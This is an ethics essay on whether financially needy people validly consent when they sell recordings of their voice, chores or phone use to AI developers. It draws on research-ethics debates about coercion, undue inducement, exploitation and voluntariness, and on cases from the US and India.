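# Whether consent holds when people in need sell their voice, likeness or thinking to AI developers

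## What people sell to AI developers and what valid consent requires

AI developers train their systems on records of how people speak, move, choose and reason. For years they scraped much of this material or bought it from publishers and data brokers. Now they and their suppliers also buy it from individuals, who record their phone calls, film their hands while cooking, install trackers on their phones or let a company scan their irises. Courts and regulators have already ruled on the trade in iris scans. Some sellers need the money to live, while others could easily do without it. Research ethics has long dealt with a similar problem in paying people to take part in medical studies. If people agree because they need the money, is their consent valid, and can the deal be wrong even if it is?

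### Three markets and their prices

Neon, an American app that launched in September 2025, pays people to record their phone calls and sells the recordings for AI training. According to heise online's *For AI training*, it initially paid 15 cents a minute when only one caller used the app and 30 cents a minute to each caller when both did, up to $30 a day. A caller could therefore earn $9 or $18 an hour. Malwarebytes' *Neon App pays users to record their phone calls* (2025) quoted a commenter who thought that an hour a day of invented conversation with a friend would make $900 a month. At the higher rate it would make about $540, and $900 would take 100 minutes a day, but the commenter clearly planned to treat the app as a job. Within weeks a security flaw exposed callers' transcripts and audio, and Neon shut the service down. It relaunched in early November and had $25 million in funding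 by March 2026, according to Aiello's *Would You Share Your Phone Calls With a Company to Make Money?* (2026). Neon's App Store page now advertises pay for every minute of conversation with other Neon users.

Verb lets people sell data about what they do on their phones. Generation Lab, a youth polling company, launched it in May 2025, offering people $50 or more a month to install a tracker that logged what they browsed, bought and streamed. Axios' *Gen Z's new side hustle* (2025) compared the arrangement to selling blood plasma. In August 2026 Verb opened a marketplace where, according to Axios' *Verb lets you sell your data to AI labs for training*, sellers choose which categories of data to share, set their own price using Verb's estimate as a guide, and can refuse particular buyers. Verb's chief executive, Cyrus Beschloss, expects AI labs to buy the most. It is unclear whether they will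 pay what sellers ask, since earlier attempts to pay consumers directly for their data struggled to catch on.

Robotics companies want film of people doing housework, because a robot cannot learn hand movements from what is already on the internet. Instawork, a San Francisco staffing company better known for supplying line cooks, recruits people to make it. Komando (2026), in *Robotics companies pay people to film themselves doing dishes and chores*, reported that American rates in September 2026 were roughly $13 to $25 an hour, with some recordings paying up to $50, and that one man got $80 for two hours. Some jobs require five cameras worn on the head, chest and wrists. Workers who don't follow the instructions, for instance by letting their hands drift out of view, lose the footage and the pay, so they can earn much less than an advertised $20 an hour. A Wired reporter who tried several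 such platforms made $21.55 in a week, according to Tech Brew's *The next AI gold rush is your laundry pile*. Kled, another company in this market, points to a truck driver who makes up to $8,000 a month filming potholes, but Tech Brew thought such earnings unusual.

In India the same work costs buyers much less. Nagireddy Sriramyachandra, a 25-year-old housewife in Chennai, films herself slicing mangoes for the data company Objectways at 250 rupees an hour, just over two dollars. "Who else will give you 250 rupees an hour just for doing housework?" she asked in Dawn's *Folding clothes, making coffee and sandwich* (2026). Instawork's lowest American rate is five or six times that. Kava and Sigamany's *Bengaluru market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace them* (2026) reported that Instawork also pays market vendors in Bengaluru to wear head cameras while they work. The rate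 there was initially 300 rupees an hour. Sushmitha, a tailor and one of the vendors, knew that the robots might one day do her job. When the reporters asked if she was all right with that, she said it "doesn't feel okay", but the money was coming in now, according to Newslaundry (2026), which carried the same report.

### Labour, recordings and imitation

Sellers in these markets do not all give up the same thing. Some sell labour on material that comes from other people. Mercor, for example, helps AI companies hire people with expert knowledge to judge the outputs of models or to write new training data. Anyone who labels, produces or records data for AI systems for pay is a data worker, but a person who rates a model's answers parts mainly with time and effort. When the shift ends, the company holds a set of ratings with little of the worker in it. (A long piece of written reasoning holds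 rather more.)

Neon's callers and the people who film chores for Instawork sell recordings of themselves. The company keeps the recording, whether of a voice or the inside of a kitchen, after the work is over. Making these recordings can also be labour. At an Objectways studio, Rani N., a 21-year-old engineering graduate, films her own hands folding a towel about 90 times a day, in clips of about four minutes each. She spends about six hours a day producing only this footage.

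A person can also sell the right to imitate them. Generation Lab used the data from each phone to build a "digital twin", a model of the owner's preferences that clients could question in a chat window. A political group that wanted to know where women under 30 get their news could ask the twins instead of the women themselves. These twins have no voice or face, unlike a digital replica, which is a computer-generated voice or image, or both, that can pass for a particular real person.

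A developer can use the same hour of speech for general training or to imitate the speaker. Humyn Labs, a Bengaluru company, records people discussing set topics for clients who want to process speech patterns and may not care who is speaking. If the licence allowed it, a developer could use the same audio to copy one speaker's voice. Neon's licence, for example, covers derivative works. What a speaker has sold therefore depends at least as much on the contract as on the recording.

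### What consent does

Valid consent is agreement that makes permissible what would otherwise wrong the person who gives it. For example, a competent patient's agreement allows a surgeon to perform an operation that would wrong her if it were done against her will.

According to Tech Times UK's *Muse Users' Brain Data Was Used To Train AI* (2026), Interaxon, which makes the Muse headband for recording brainwaves, trained an AI model on about 50,000 hours of users' recordings before it changed its privacy policy to disclose the practice. The company says that it removed names and email addresses. Even if no user ever comes to harm, the users have a complaint, because Interaxon made a decision that belonged to them. They would not have this complaint if they had given valid consent.

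Other complaints might remain, because sellers can consent only for themselves and not for others whom the sale might affect. Ponni, a 55-year-old garland maker in Bengaluru who took money to wear a phone on her forehead, told reporters in a story carried by Dawn that the next generation of people in work like hers would face a problem.

Valid consent requires competence, understanding and voluntariness. These conditions derive largely from the Belmont Report, a statement of principles for research on human subjects that a US national commission issued in April 1979. The commission listed information, comprehension and voluntariness. Understanding combines the first two, since the researcher has to disclose what matters and the subject has to take it in. The idea of competence appears earlier in the report, where the commission described an autonomous person as someone who can deliberate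 about personal goals and act on that deliberation.

Poverty does not remove competence in this sense. But people can be in an intermediate state, where they have the capacity to decide but their situation keeps them from using it well. *Vulnerability in Research* (Gordon, 2020) gives the example of a chief executive who arrives at an emergency department with chest pain. Whether scarcity, meaning too little money to meet basic needs, affects judgement in a similar way is an empirical question.

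Understanding is easier to check, and sometimes it is plainly missing. Shoba Kirubakaran packs aprons six days a week in a textile factory in Karur, in southern India, for $90 a month. She says she has been told three times to wear a GoPro camera. She did not know the footage would train robots to do her job until the reporter for NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) told her. Wearing the camera was not consent to that use, and this conclusion does not depend on any view about her poverty.

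Sushmitha, the Bengaluru tailor, is a harder case. She knew what the footage was for, and nothing suggests that she was incapable of deciding. Her unease does not invalidate her agreement, since people do a lot of paid work they would rather not do. If anything is wrong with consent like hers, it must be that it is not voluntary. A choice is voluntary when it is the person's own and others do not control it. Writers disagree about whether a lack of alternatives can also make a choice involuntary when nobody else controls it.

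### Coercion, undue inducement and exploitation

The Belmont Report says that voluntary consent must be free of coercion and undue influence. Coercion occurs when one person intentionally presents another with "an overt threat of harm" to obtain compliance. Undue influence occurs when someone offers "an excessive, unwarranted, inappropriate or improper reward or other overture" for the same purpose. The report adds that an ordinarily acceptable inducement may become undue if the person is especially vulnerable. It also acknowledges that nobody can say precisely where justifiable persuasion ends and undue influence begins.

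A threat of harm has to be judged against a baseline, because harm means being made worse off than something. On the standard account in philosophy, coercion is getting people to agree by threatening to make them worse off than they have a right to be. It would be coercion if Kirubakaran's employer held back wages she had already earned until she put on the camera, because the money is hers. (NPR did not report that this happened.) If a stranger offered her $5 to wear it, more than she earns in a day, and walked away when she declined, that would not be coercion on this account, however badly she needed the money, because the stranger would leave her no worse off than before. But one of the commission's examples of undue influence is a threat to withdraw health services that a person would otherwise have a right to, which is coercion on the standard account.

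Undue inducement is undue influence exerted through an attractive offer. Gordon gives the example of a $20 payment for a two-hour survey, which is unlikely to lead an affluent chief executive to act against his better judgement but might do so with an impoverished single mother trying to feed her children. So no amount is undue in itself. The mother may not be deciding badly, though. If the survey is harmless, taking the $20 looks like good judgement, and her greater need for the money is a reason to take it. Gordon noted that the executive might agree for $1,000 without anyone thinking him vulnerable. An inducement is undue only if it spoils the decision in some way. Some writers think it does this by distorting judgement so that people overlook risks, while others think it is enough for the offer to be irresistible.

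Exploitation means taking unfair advantage of someone, and it can happen even when that person consents and gains. A payment rule in Malawi shows how it differs from undue inducement. In November 2017, a government research committee told health researchers to pay every participant the equivalent of $10 a visit. Nyangulu, Mungwira and colleagues (2019), in *Compensation of subjects for participation in biomedical research in resource-limited settings*, supported payment in principle. They argued that drug companies and investigators earn money from research, and that giving participants no direct benefit would amount to exploiting them, especially when poor people take part in studies that benefit the well off. But over 60% of Malawians live on less than $2 a day, and they feared that $10 could easily unduly influence people that poor.

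Concern about exploitation is a reason to pay more, while a common remedy for undue inducement is to cap the payment. If Objectways raised Sriramyachandra's 250 rupees to the American rate, that would weaken the charge that it exploits her but strengthen the charge that she could not sensibly weigh the offer.

The idea of undue inducement also fits research better than work. Nyangulu and colleagues thought that payment should not be a person's only reason for undergoing research procedures, but few people would ask that of a job. Filming chores for Instawork is more or less a job, so a critic who calls its pay an undue inducement needs a reason beyond the fact that people do it for the money. Selling a permanent licence to one's voice is less obviously like working for a day's wages.

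### An invented case and four positions

Real cases tend to combine poor disclosure, low pay and need. The following case is invented to separate them.

A woman needs $8 a day for food, housing and other basics, but she can earn only $5 a day from casual work. A company offers her $15 for an hour of voice recording under a perpetual licence, which lets it use the material with no end date. The session would replace that day's casual work. In her present need, she would accept anything above $5. If she already had enough to live on, she would refuse anything under $40, because she dislikes the idea of strangers using her voice indefinitely. The company would pay up to $60. She is a competent adult who understands the licence, and nobody threatens her.

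At $15, she ends the day $10 better off than without the offer, and she can cover her basics. The company gets something it values at $60. For her, the $15 is survival-level pay, meaning pay that goes on food, housing or other basic needs. She also has no acceptable alternative, meaning no other option that would cover those needs, because casual work leaves her $3 short. Her need lowers the least she will take from $40 to just over $5. Yet at any price from $40 to $60, she would sell willingly even if she were secure, and the company would still buy.

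The commission faced a version of this difficulty when it considered prisoners. Respect for persons seemed to require giving them the chance to volunteer for research, but also protecting them from prison conditions that might push them into studies they would otherwise refuse. The commission did not settle the matter, and wrote that in most hard cases respect means balancing competing claims.

There are four main positions on payment and need. The first is that the woman's consent is valid, because the company gave her another option and did not threaten her. The second is that she does not accept freely, because she cannot afford to refuse. The third is that her consent is valid but the company still wrongs her by using her need to buy for $15 what she would otherwise sell for no less than $40. The fourth is that the law should bar or limit such sales even if she consents, either because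 a person's voice or likeness is the wrong kind of thing to sell on these terms or because the trade harms other people.

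## The case that payment does not undermine the consent of people in need

The woman in the invented case accepts $15 because she needs the money. Defenders of payment grant this but deny that it undermines her consent. They argue, in work developed for medical research, that an offer of money cannot coerce anyone and can unduly induce someone only if it leads them to take an unreasonable risk. The claim about coercion applies to any buyer, but the claim about undue inducement depends on ethics review, which companies that buy voices and film rarely have to go through.

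### Why a genuine offer does not coerce

These defenders use a test of coercion from the political philosopher Alan Wertheimer, which he and the bioethicist Franklin Miller applied to paid studies in *Payment for research participation* (2008). Under this test, A's proposal coerces B in a way that invalidates B's consent only if B has no reasonable alternative to accepting and A would violate B's rights, or fail to meet an obligation to B, if B refused.

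The first condition depends on what A will do if B says no. A mugger who demands a wallet at knifepoint plans to stab anyone who refuses, and his victim has a right not to be stabbed. A researcher who offers $200 for a weekend of tests plans to ask someone else, so the offer adds an option without removing any. (A gunman can word a threat as an offer not to shoot, which is why defenders speak of "genuine" offers.)

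Like the standard account, the test starts from what people have a right to. *Paying Research Participants* (Largent and Fernandez Lynch, 2017) defends that baseline with two cases from Wertheimer and Miller. In the first, a national health service employs a doctor to treat patients for free, but he refuses to treat a patient without a fee. A patient who won't pay ends up no sicker than before, but the doctor still coerces him because he owes the patient treatment. In the second, a prosecutor offers a defendant a lighter sentence for a guilty plea and will otherwise go to trial. Both outcomes are worse for the defendant than his present position, but the prosecutor does not coerce him because she is entitled to try him. On this view, whether a proposal is coercive depends on what the person making it owes the person receiving it, however bad the recipient's options are.

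Most victims of coercion lack a reasonable alternative, but Wertheimer (2012), in *Coercion and Undue Inducement in Research*, argued that this second condition is not what makes them victims. He called the common view that it is enough by itself attractive but mistaken. A patient who will die without surgery has no reasonable alternative to it, yet nobody concludes that her consent is invalid. Nor do people usually say that someone who takes an unpleasant job to support a family has been coerced. Wertheimer therefore rejected the phrase "coercion through lack of income", which David Rothman had used about poor patients who join drug trials.

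The surgery case shows that a lack of alternatives does not always defeat consent. But a lack of alternatives could still defeat consent when a company records a stranger's voice, because the company, unlike a surgeon, is not acting for that person's good. The unpleasant job is a closer match, but it persuades only those who already think that people validly agree to jobs they take out of need. Even so, most philosophers and bioethicists who have analysed coercion conclude that payment does not coerce, as Millum and Garnett (2019) acknowledge in *How Payment For Research Participation Can Be Coercive*, though they disagree.

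Wertheimer thought the dispute had practical consequences, and he discussed the death of Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a mild form of a rare metabolic disorder. In 1999 Gelsinger joined a gene-therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania and died four days after the injection. The researchers had designed the therapy for newborns with a severe and almost always fatal form of the disease, and had planned to test it on those newborns. Others persuaded the researchers to use adults, who could consent for themselves. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan held that the parents of dying infants could not give informed consent because they were "coerced by the disease of the child". Wertheimer disagreed. On his test only a person can coerce, because a disease has no obligations to anyone, and neither does poverty.

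### When an inducement is undue

Wertheimer and Miller allowed that payment might sometimes be an undue inducement even though it never coerces. Ezekiel Emanuel, another bioethicist, went further. Emanuel (2004), in *Ending Concerns about Undue Inducement*, argued that such charges are almost always mistaken in clinical research. By his definition, which Largent and Fernandez Lynch quote at length, an undue inducement has four features:

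- It offers something the person wants.
- The offer is excessive or irresistible.
- It makes the person judge badly.
- The bad judgement exposes the person to a substantial risk of serious harm.

An offer that lacks any of these is a mere inducement, like a salary. The ordinary purpose of paying people is to get them to do something they would not do for free.

Emanuel then noted that an ethics board (in the United States, an institutional review board) must approve a study before a researcher makes anyone an offer. The board may approve it only if the prospect of benefit to the participants, or the value of the knowledge, outweighs the risks, and it may not count the payment as a benefit. So a reasonable person could join an approved study without being paid. Payment does not make the procedures more dangerous, so someone who joins for the money takes no unreasonable risk, even if they barely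 thought about it, and the fourth feature is missing. In 2005 Emanuel wrote that undue inducement "cannot occur in otherwise ethical clinical research".

If this is right, no payment is too high. In *Filthy Lucre or Fitting Offer?*, Largent, Emanuel and Fernandez Lynch accept this conclusion for studies that have passed a properly working review.

Largent and Fernandez Lynch had earlier made an exception. A board judges a study for a whole population, without knowing the individuals who will join. High pay might draw a devout Jehovah's Witness into an approved study that requires a blood transfusion. The board would have been right about the risks, but she would still be acting against her deepest commitments. High pay may also tempt people to lie about their medical history, which exposes them to the risks screening was meant to prevent. Largent and Fernandez Lynch concluded that undue inducement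 is unlikely in approved research, but not impossible. They also cited studies in which higher pay did not lead people to overlook risks.

### What ethics boards believe

Ethics boards worry about payment even though it is rarely a problem. Largent and Fernandez Lynch blame "research exceptionalism", the belief that taking risks in research differs in kind from taking them elsewhere. They examined nine arguments for treating payment in research more strictly than other pay and rejected all of them. One argument is that research needs special care because participants take risks for the benefit of others, but commercial fishing is dangerous too, and it benefits others only by supplying fish they like to eat. Another is that participants often misunderstand what they sign, but so do people who take out mortgages. Largent and Fernandez Lynch thought that boards should worry less about whether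 participants are paid too much and more about whether they are paid enough.

The best evidence of what boards think comes from a national survey that Wertheimer and Miller helped to run, reported by Largent, Grady and colleagues in *Money, Coercion, and Undue Inducement*. In 2010, 610 American ethics-board members and other research-ethics professionals responded, a response rate of 44%. About 91% agreed that threatening people with harm coerces them, which generally fits Wertheimer's test. But 82% also said that payment coerces people if it makes them feel they have no reasonable alternative, and 65% said that payment coerces people if they would not otherwise have taken part.

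The respondents defined undue influence just as broadly. Almost all (98%) thought that payment is an undue influence if it distorts a person's view of the risks, but 81% thought it is one whenever the person would not have taken part without being paid. By that second standard, nearly every wage is an undue influence. Largent, Grady and colleagues doubted that the same respondents would apply it to a bioethicist who gives a talk because she is offered a $1,000 fee.

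The survey also described Mary, who lives in an American inner city, has lost her job and joins an early-stage malaria vaccine study because she needs the money. She feels that she has "no reasonable alternative but to participate". Only 24% of respondents thought she was coerced, although 82% had endorsed a general statement that fits her exactly. This helps Wertheimer, since most respondents dropped the broad idea of coercion when judging a specific person. However, most still thought something was wrong with her decision. Of all respondents, 64% thought she was unduly influenced, and her stated trouble was lack of money, not confusion about the risks.

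In 2015 Largent and Fernandez Lynch ran a smaller survey at research institutions affiliated with Harvard and got similar answers from 231 board members, investigators and other staff. About 69% said that offers of payment can be coercive, and 67% said that paying research subjects is different from paying people in other settings. The response rates for the survey's two parts were only 17% and 7%, so it is weak evidence of what anyone else thinks. They also read the payment policies of 13 boards. Most did not define coercion, and one described it as inducing people with compensation that "would be difficult to refuse".

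Members of the public share this worry, but it does not make them want lower payments. Grimwade, Savulescu and colleagues (2020), in *Payment in challenge studies*, asked 264 people in Britain about research that deliberately infects healthy volunteers. Of these, 57% agreed that large payments could force people to take part, and 72% agreed that such payments could impair judgement. On average, respondents still thought that volunteers should get about three times the minimum wage.

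These surveys cannot show which idea of coercion is correct. Largent and Fernandez Lynch already accept Wertheimer's test, so they call the majority confused. Someone who rejects the test could read the same results as evidence that it leaves something out.

### The argument applied to the voice recording

The woman who sells an hour of her voice has no acceptable alternative, so her case meets the second condition of Wertheimer's test. It does not meet the first, which depends on what the company will do to her if she refuses. The company will record someone else, and she has no right to its $15. Even if it owes her a fair price, perhaps the $40 she would insist on if she were secure, it owes that only if it buys, so it would owe her nothing if she refused.

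If her government owes her enough to live on and doesn't provide it, the government wrongs her. But the company is not threatening to withhold anything the government owes her.

The result could change if the company had caused her need. Largent, Emanuel and Fernandez Lynch clear researchers of coercion only if the researchers did not themselves remove the participants' other options. If the company also assigns her casual work and will cancel shifts it has already promised her unless she records, that is coercion, because she has a right to those shifts. Suppose instead that she narrated audiobooks until the company's synthetic voices undercut her. The company would then have contributed to her poverty, but it would still pass Wertheimer's test, because competing with someone does not usually violate their rights.

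On Emanuel's definition, the $15 is something she wants, and it is irresistible in the sense that she cannot afford to turn it down. It is harder to say that she judges badly. Like the mother offered $20 for a survey, she needs the money, which is a good reason to take it. That she would ask for more if she were financially secure does not show that she is making a mistake. She is also not much like the Jehovah's Witness, because enough money would overcome her objection to the licence.

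That leaves the risk of serious harm. A perpetual licence might one day let someone impersonate her to her family or her bank, or it might never cause any harm. In a medical study, an ethics board would have assessed the risks before anyone approached her, but nobody has done so here.

### Who checks the risk

Emanuel's conclusion holds only for research that meets the other ethical requirements. Largent, Emanuel and Fernandez Lynch say that if the oversight system is unreliable, "the problem runs much deeper than offers of payment". They think it would then be problematic to offer people the chance to take part at all. *Compensation for cures*, which defends high pay for volunteers in infection studies, doubts that money affects consent "when appropriate checks are in place", but accepts that desperation can invalidate consent.

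In the United States, the checks on research come mainly from the Common Rule, the federal regulations on research with human participants. Investigators must seek consent in circumstances that "minimize the possibility of coercion or undue influence", although the regulations define neither term, as Largent, Grady and colleagues point out. The Common Rule lists economically disadvantaged people among those who may be vulnerable to such pressure and requires additional safeguards when a study is likely to include them, but it does not forbid paying them. The Belmont Report had warned that researchers might keep choosing poor people because they were easy to find or manipulate.

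Most commercial purchases of data fall outside these rules. The Common Rule binds only institutions that accept federal funds or have agreed to follow it (Kaushik, Lipton and London, 2022, *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*). A privately funded company that has not agreed to follow the rule can buy recordings from anyone without asking an ethics board.

Even universities bound by the Common Rule need approval only for research on human subjects. Research means a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge", which may not describe a company improving its own product. A human subject is a living person *about* whom an investigator obtains information, either by dealing with the person and then using or analysing the results, or by working with private information that identifies the person. Many low-risk studies qualify for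 an exemption, but according to Kaushik and colleagues, a board has to certify it, not the researchers themselves.

The word "about" excludes a lot of data work. When a worker labels the nouns and verbs in a text, the labels come from the worker but are about the text. Kaushik and colleagues argue that such workers assist the research team. Researchers sometimes do the same labelling themselves, and nobody thinks they are then experimenting on themselves. By contrast, another team asked crowdworkers to write seven truths and seven plausible lies each, then analysed how deception varied with age and gender. Those workers were human subjects, because the data and the analysis were about them.

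Voice recordings are harder to classify. A developer training a speech recogniser uses a call only as an example of how people talk, but the recording may also identify the caller and contain private conversation. A federally funded laboratory that bought recordings from Neon might therefore need approval to use them, even if Neon needed none to collect them.

Kaushik and colleagues also found a loophole. One team can collect data from workers, use only the parts that are not about them, and release the whole set without names. A second team can then study the workers through that data without dealing with them. The two projects may not need review, although a single team doing both would. Researchers have done something like this by using published datasets to train models that predict which anonymous worker wrote a given passage. Kaushik and colleagues proposed closing part of the gap by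 counting the release of data, as well as its use, when deciding whether a project needs review. The commercial trade splits the work in the same way, since Neon and Objectways collect recordings that other companies will use.

*The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (Hawkins and Mittelstadt, 2023) gives some idea of how often researchers report a review. It compares disclosures in papers whose authors had collected data from crowdworkers. The AI papers came from two leading conferences (NeurIPS and ICLR) and Springer's AI journals, and the others came from CHI, a conference on human–computer interaction, and Springer's psychology journals.

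| Papers | Number | Disclosed ethics review | Disclosed pay | Disclosed consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR, 2018–22 | 128 | 5% | 10% | 3% |
| NeurIPS, 2018–21 | 143 | 10% | 24% | 8% |
| Springer AI, 2018–21 | 275 | 11% | 22% | 11% |
| CHI, 2022 | 66 | 42% | 74% | 41% |
| Springer psychology, 2021 | 268 | 72% | 65% | 72% |

Part of the gap arises because the papers did different kinds of research. About 95% of the psychology papers studied people's behaviour, compared with 15% at NeurIPS, where most workers rated model outputs. Among behavioural studies alone, 73% of the psychology papers disclosed a review, compared with 10 of 22 at NeurIPS and none of 9 at ICLR. The table suggests that AI researchers are much less used to reporting a review, but it does not show that nine in ten NeurIPS projects skipped one they needed, because a paper that mentions no review may still have had one.

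In 2021 NeurIPS introduced a checklist with questions for authors about pay and ethics approval. The share of papers disclosing pay rose from 12% to 54% in a year, while the share disclosing ethics review went from 18% to 19%. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), a later audit of 1,603 papers on language processing, did not count ethics review but found that authors still often left out what they paid.

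*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) explains that it had no ethics review because its annotators did "work-for-hire annotation", which fell below the threshold for review at the authors' institution. The annotators were rating the wording of synthetic policies, and it is hard to see what a board would have protected them from. Selling one's voice is different, but a buyer could describe that as work for hire too. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) advises developers who have no ethics board to follow its practices anyway. This is sensible, but a developer that checks its own purchases is not an independent reviewer.

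Molina, Tubaro and colleagues (2023), in *Research Ethics in the Age of Digital Platforms*, object that scientists apply a "double morality" to in-person participants and microworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. In-person participants can leave a study without penalty, while a microworker who drops out loses a chance to improve the success score that determines which tasks they see next. Molina and colleagues surveyed 1,477 microworkers in Spain and Latin America and interviewed 57 of them. One young man in Argentina described a job in which he filmed his own face imitating surprise, fear and crying for a German client, who paid only if it liked the result. Molina and colleagues want ethics boards to treat microworkers as a vulnerable population and to make researchers justify using them at all.

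Their point about withdrawal is strong because it does not depend on any view about poverty. A rating system that penalises people for leaving puts pressure on them that a clinic would not be allowed to apply. But they also argue that microworkers do not participate freely because they need the money to make ends meet. This assumes that need undermines consent, which Wertheimer denies.

### The comparison with ordinary jobs

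A defender could reply that ordinary jobs have no ethics board either. Nobody reviews an offer of work in a coal mine to decide whether a reasonable person could accept it, yet nobody thinks this makes the miner's consent invalid. Largent, Emanuel and Fernandez Lynch wrote, "Most people have no choice but to work for money to survive." Requiring a review before someone films herself folding towels would apply research exceptionalism to work that is not research. Kaushik and colleagues, who are not defending high pay, also think labour law should protect crowdworkers who are not human subjects. The NeurIPS guidelines are already close to this position. As reproduced in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026), they call for at least the minimum wage and note that the need for ethics approval depends on the country.

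The lack of a review does not invalidate consent, because a risk can be reasonable even if no committee has judged it so. For Rani N., the graduate who films herself folding towels, the work is probably more boring than dangerous, and a review board would have little to add.

But the miner has other protections. In many countries the law sets a minimum wage, limits the hazards an employer may expose him to, and compensates him if he is injured. Like an ethics board, these rules exclude some bad offers before anyone has to decide whether to accept them. Crowdworkers often have no employment contract, as Hawkins and Mittelstadt note, and Molina and colleagues found that clients on microwork platforms can pay as little as they like or refuse to pay at all. The comparison with mining therefore best supports consent to data work where labour law covers that work. A seller protected by neither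 an ethics board nor labour law is worse placed than the research participant or the miner.

A perpetual licence also differs from a dangerous job. Most of a miner's risk ends when he leaves the mine (though some diseases appear later), and regulators have long records of how miners get hurt. The woman's risk begins after the recording session and depends on what future holders of the licence do with her voice. Largent and Fernandez Lynch argue that people who face unknown risks should be paid more. That may be fair, but it does not help Emanuel's argument, which leaves payment out. An ethics board can ignore payment because the knowledge a study produces may justify the risk on its own. If the woman's $15 is ignored, she gets nothing from the sale, so no benefit remains to weigh against even a small risk.

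So the money has to count, as wages do, and with no reviewer, she has to decide for herself whether $15 is enough for what might happen to her. She may well decide competently, and on Wertheimer's test the company does not coerce her either way. But Emanuel's guarantee that she cannot be unduly induced no longer holds. Whether she has been unduly induced depends on how well she can judge the licence while she is short of money.

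## The case that an offer one cannot afford to refuse is not freely accepted

Suppose the woman in the invented case knows what a future holder of the licence might do with her voice, gives that risk its proper weight and takes the $15 anyway. There are still two arguments that she does not accept freely. One, from recent research ethics, concerns people who take part in research against their own wishes because the money is hard to refuse. The other, from political philosophy, concerns people who have no acceptable alternative. The two arguments lead to different conclusions about whether paying more would help.

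### Reluctance without misjudgement

Al, Brehaut and colleagues (2026), in *The ethical permissibility of financial incentives*, accept much of the defence of payment, including Emanuel's claim that ethics review keeps the risks of a trial reasonable. They object that writers like Emanuel treat undue inducement as a problem about risk. This overlooks the person who sees the risks accurately, strongly wants to stay out of a trial, perhaps because she distrusts the researchers, and joins because she needs the money. If she cannot resist an offer she wants to resist, the offer controls her, and Al and colleagues think this is wrong even when the trial is quite safe.

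Most people are a little reluctant to go to work, so the argument needs a way to tell harmless reluctance from harmful reluctance. Al and colleagues allow that a person may wish she had more options without anything being wrong. They borrow a test from the philosopher John Christman, based on whether she would feel alienated from her decision if she reflected on how she came to make it. If she would, there is reason to think that outside influences imposed the decision on her. They suggest looking for this indirectly, by checking whether trials with large incentives have more dropouts and regret than similar trials with small ones.

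It is unclear how Sushmitha, the Bengaluru tailor who said that wearing the camera "doesn't feel okay", would fare on this test. Looking back, she might stand by her decision to take the money, or she might feel that her need for it had left her no real choice. The proposed measurements would also work badly for a perpetual licence, because the seller cannot withdraw and researchers therefore could not measure dropout, although they could still ask her about regret.

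The argument covers only incentives, which is money researchers offer solely to get people to join. Incentives go beyond reimbursing participants for expenses like travel and parking or compensating them for their time and inconvenience. In the 2010 survey of American research-ethics professionals, 97% thought it acceptable to reimburse healthy volunteers, but only 58% thought it acceptable to motivate them with incentives. Al and colleagues argue that researchers who pay too little compensation may exploit participants, but that limiting incentives exploits no one because nobody has a claim to them. They suggest a limit of 100 euros until better evidence is available.

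That figure is a stopgap, as they more or less admit. They cite a study across five trials in which offering £100 in the invitation letter led to a 5% increase in patients who consented. The money persuaded some people, but this doesn't show that they were reluctant. The same sum is also worth much more to some people than to others. For the woman in the invented case, 100 euros is the pay for more than 20 days of casual work.

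Most data pay is compensation, not an incentive in this sense. Rani N., for example, earns wages for the hours she spends folding towels. The woman's $15 is harder to classify. But if compensation should cover what she gives up by granting the licence, and she would want $40 for that if she were financially secure, then $15 is too little compensation and contains no incentive to limit. The limit would matter if a company paid a fair rate for the recording and then added a $200 bonus for signing by Friday.

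Some bioethicists doubt that incentives are a separate category. Różyńska (2022), in *The ethical anatomy of payment for research participants*, argues that incentives are defined by the researcher's intention, while the other categories are defined by the payment's effect on the participant's finances. She divides pay that leaves people better off into rewards, which should match the value of what they contribute, and prices, which depend on supply and demand. A company that buys recordings is paying a price. Al and colleagues reply that the categories differ in how each payment is justified. Even if they are right, someone who is short of money will find $15 hard to refuse whatever the payer calls it. Al and colleagues' worry about reluctance therefore seems to apply to wages, even though their limit does not.

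They resist this extension, arguing that trial participants let others use their bodies, usually without exercising any skill, and that people have a special interest in deciding what happens to their bodies. They also fear that the public would lose trust in medicine if people joined trials against their will. They say it may be acceptable for some people to go to the office reluctantly. Rating a model's answers is a lot like office work. Selling one's voice is more like joining a trial, because it takes little skill and gives others lasting use of something close to the body, although it doesn't involve testing a drug on the seller.

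### Choosing because nothing else is acceptable

The political philosopher Serena Olsaretti makes no such exception for work. According to Bornschein's *Should Libertarians Reject the Free Market?* (2022), she defines a choice as non-voluntary if and only if the person makes it because she believes that her alternatives are unacceptable. The standard of acceptability is objective, so a man who thinks champagne is the only acceptable drink still drinks it voluntarily. Olsaretti does not give a complete list of unacceptable alternatives, but she includes going without food, water or shelter. She often uses the example of a worker who takes a dangerous, badly paid job because the alternative is starvation.

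On this account, whether a choice is voluntary depends on why someone makes it, not on how many options they have. *The Concept of Voluntariness* (Colburn, 2008) retells two of Olsaretti's cases. Daisy lives in a city in the middle of a desert and wants to leave. She is free to go because nobody would stop her, but she stays non-voluntarily because she would die on the way. Wendy lives in a city with an impenetrable fence around it. She is not free to leave, but she stays voluntarily because she is happy there and would stay even without the fence.

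Because the definition depends on what people believe, a mistake can make a choice non-voluntary. Colburn's example is a bank manager who opens the safe for a robber because she wrongly thinks his gun is loaded. Similarly, a seller who wrongly thinks no other work would cover her rent accepts a recording job non-voluntarily, and telling her about the other work might be enough to change that.

Colburn also narrows the account by counting an alternative as unacceptable only if it would seriously harm the chooser, or people whose well-being she treats as her own. Otherwise, a strong swimmer who felt he had no acceptable alternative to saving a drowning baby would count as saving it non-voluntarily, which seems odd. Colburn adds that a choice is non-voluntary only if avoiding such harm is the sole reason for it. A woman who needs rent money but would have recorded her voice anyway out of curiosity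 therefore does so voluntarily. Olsaretti, in *The Concept of Voluntariness – A Reply*, accepted his point about beliefs but held that the moral character of the options should count too. That disagreement makes little difference for people who sell data to buy food.

The economist Anthony de Jasay objected, in Econlib's *Trying the Free Market. Part II. Unacceptable*, that acceptability is a matter of degree, while Olsaretti needs a sharp line between just and unjust exchanges. Nobody could say exactly how much food is enough, but the law often sets precise limits on matters of degree, as with minimum wages. Some cases, like that of the woman selling her voice, are also far from the line.

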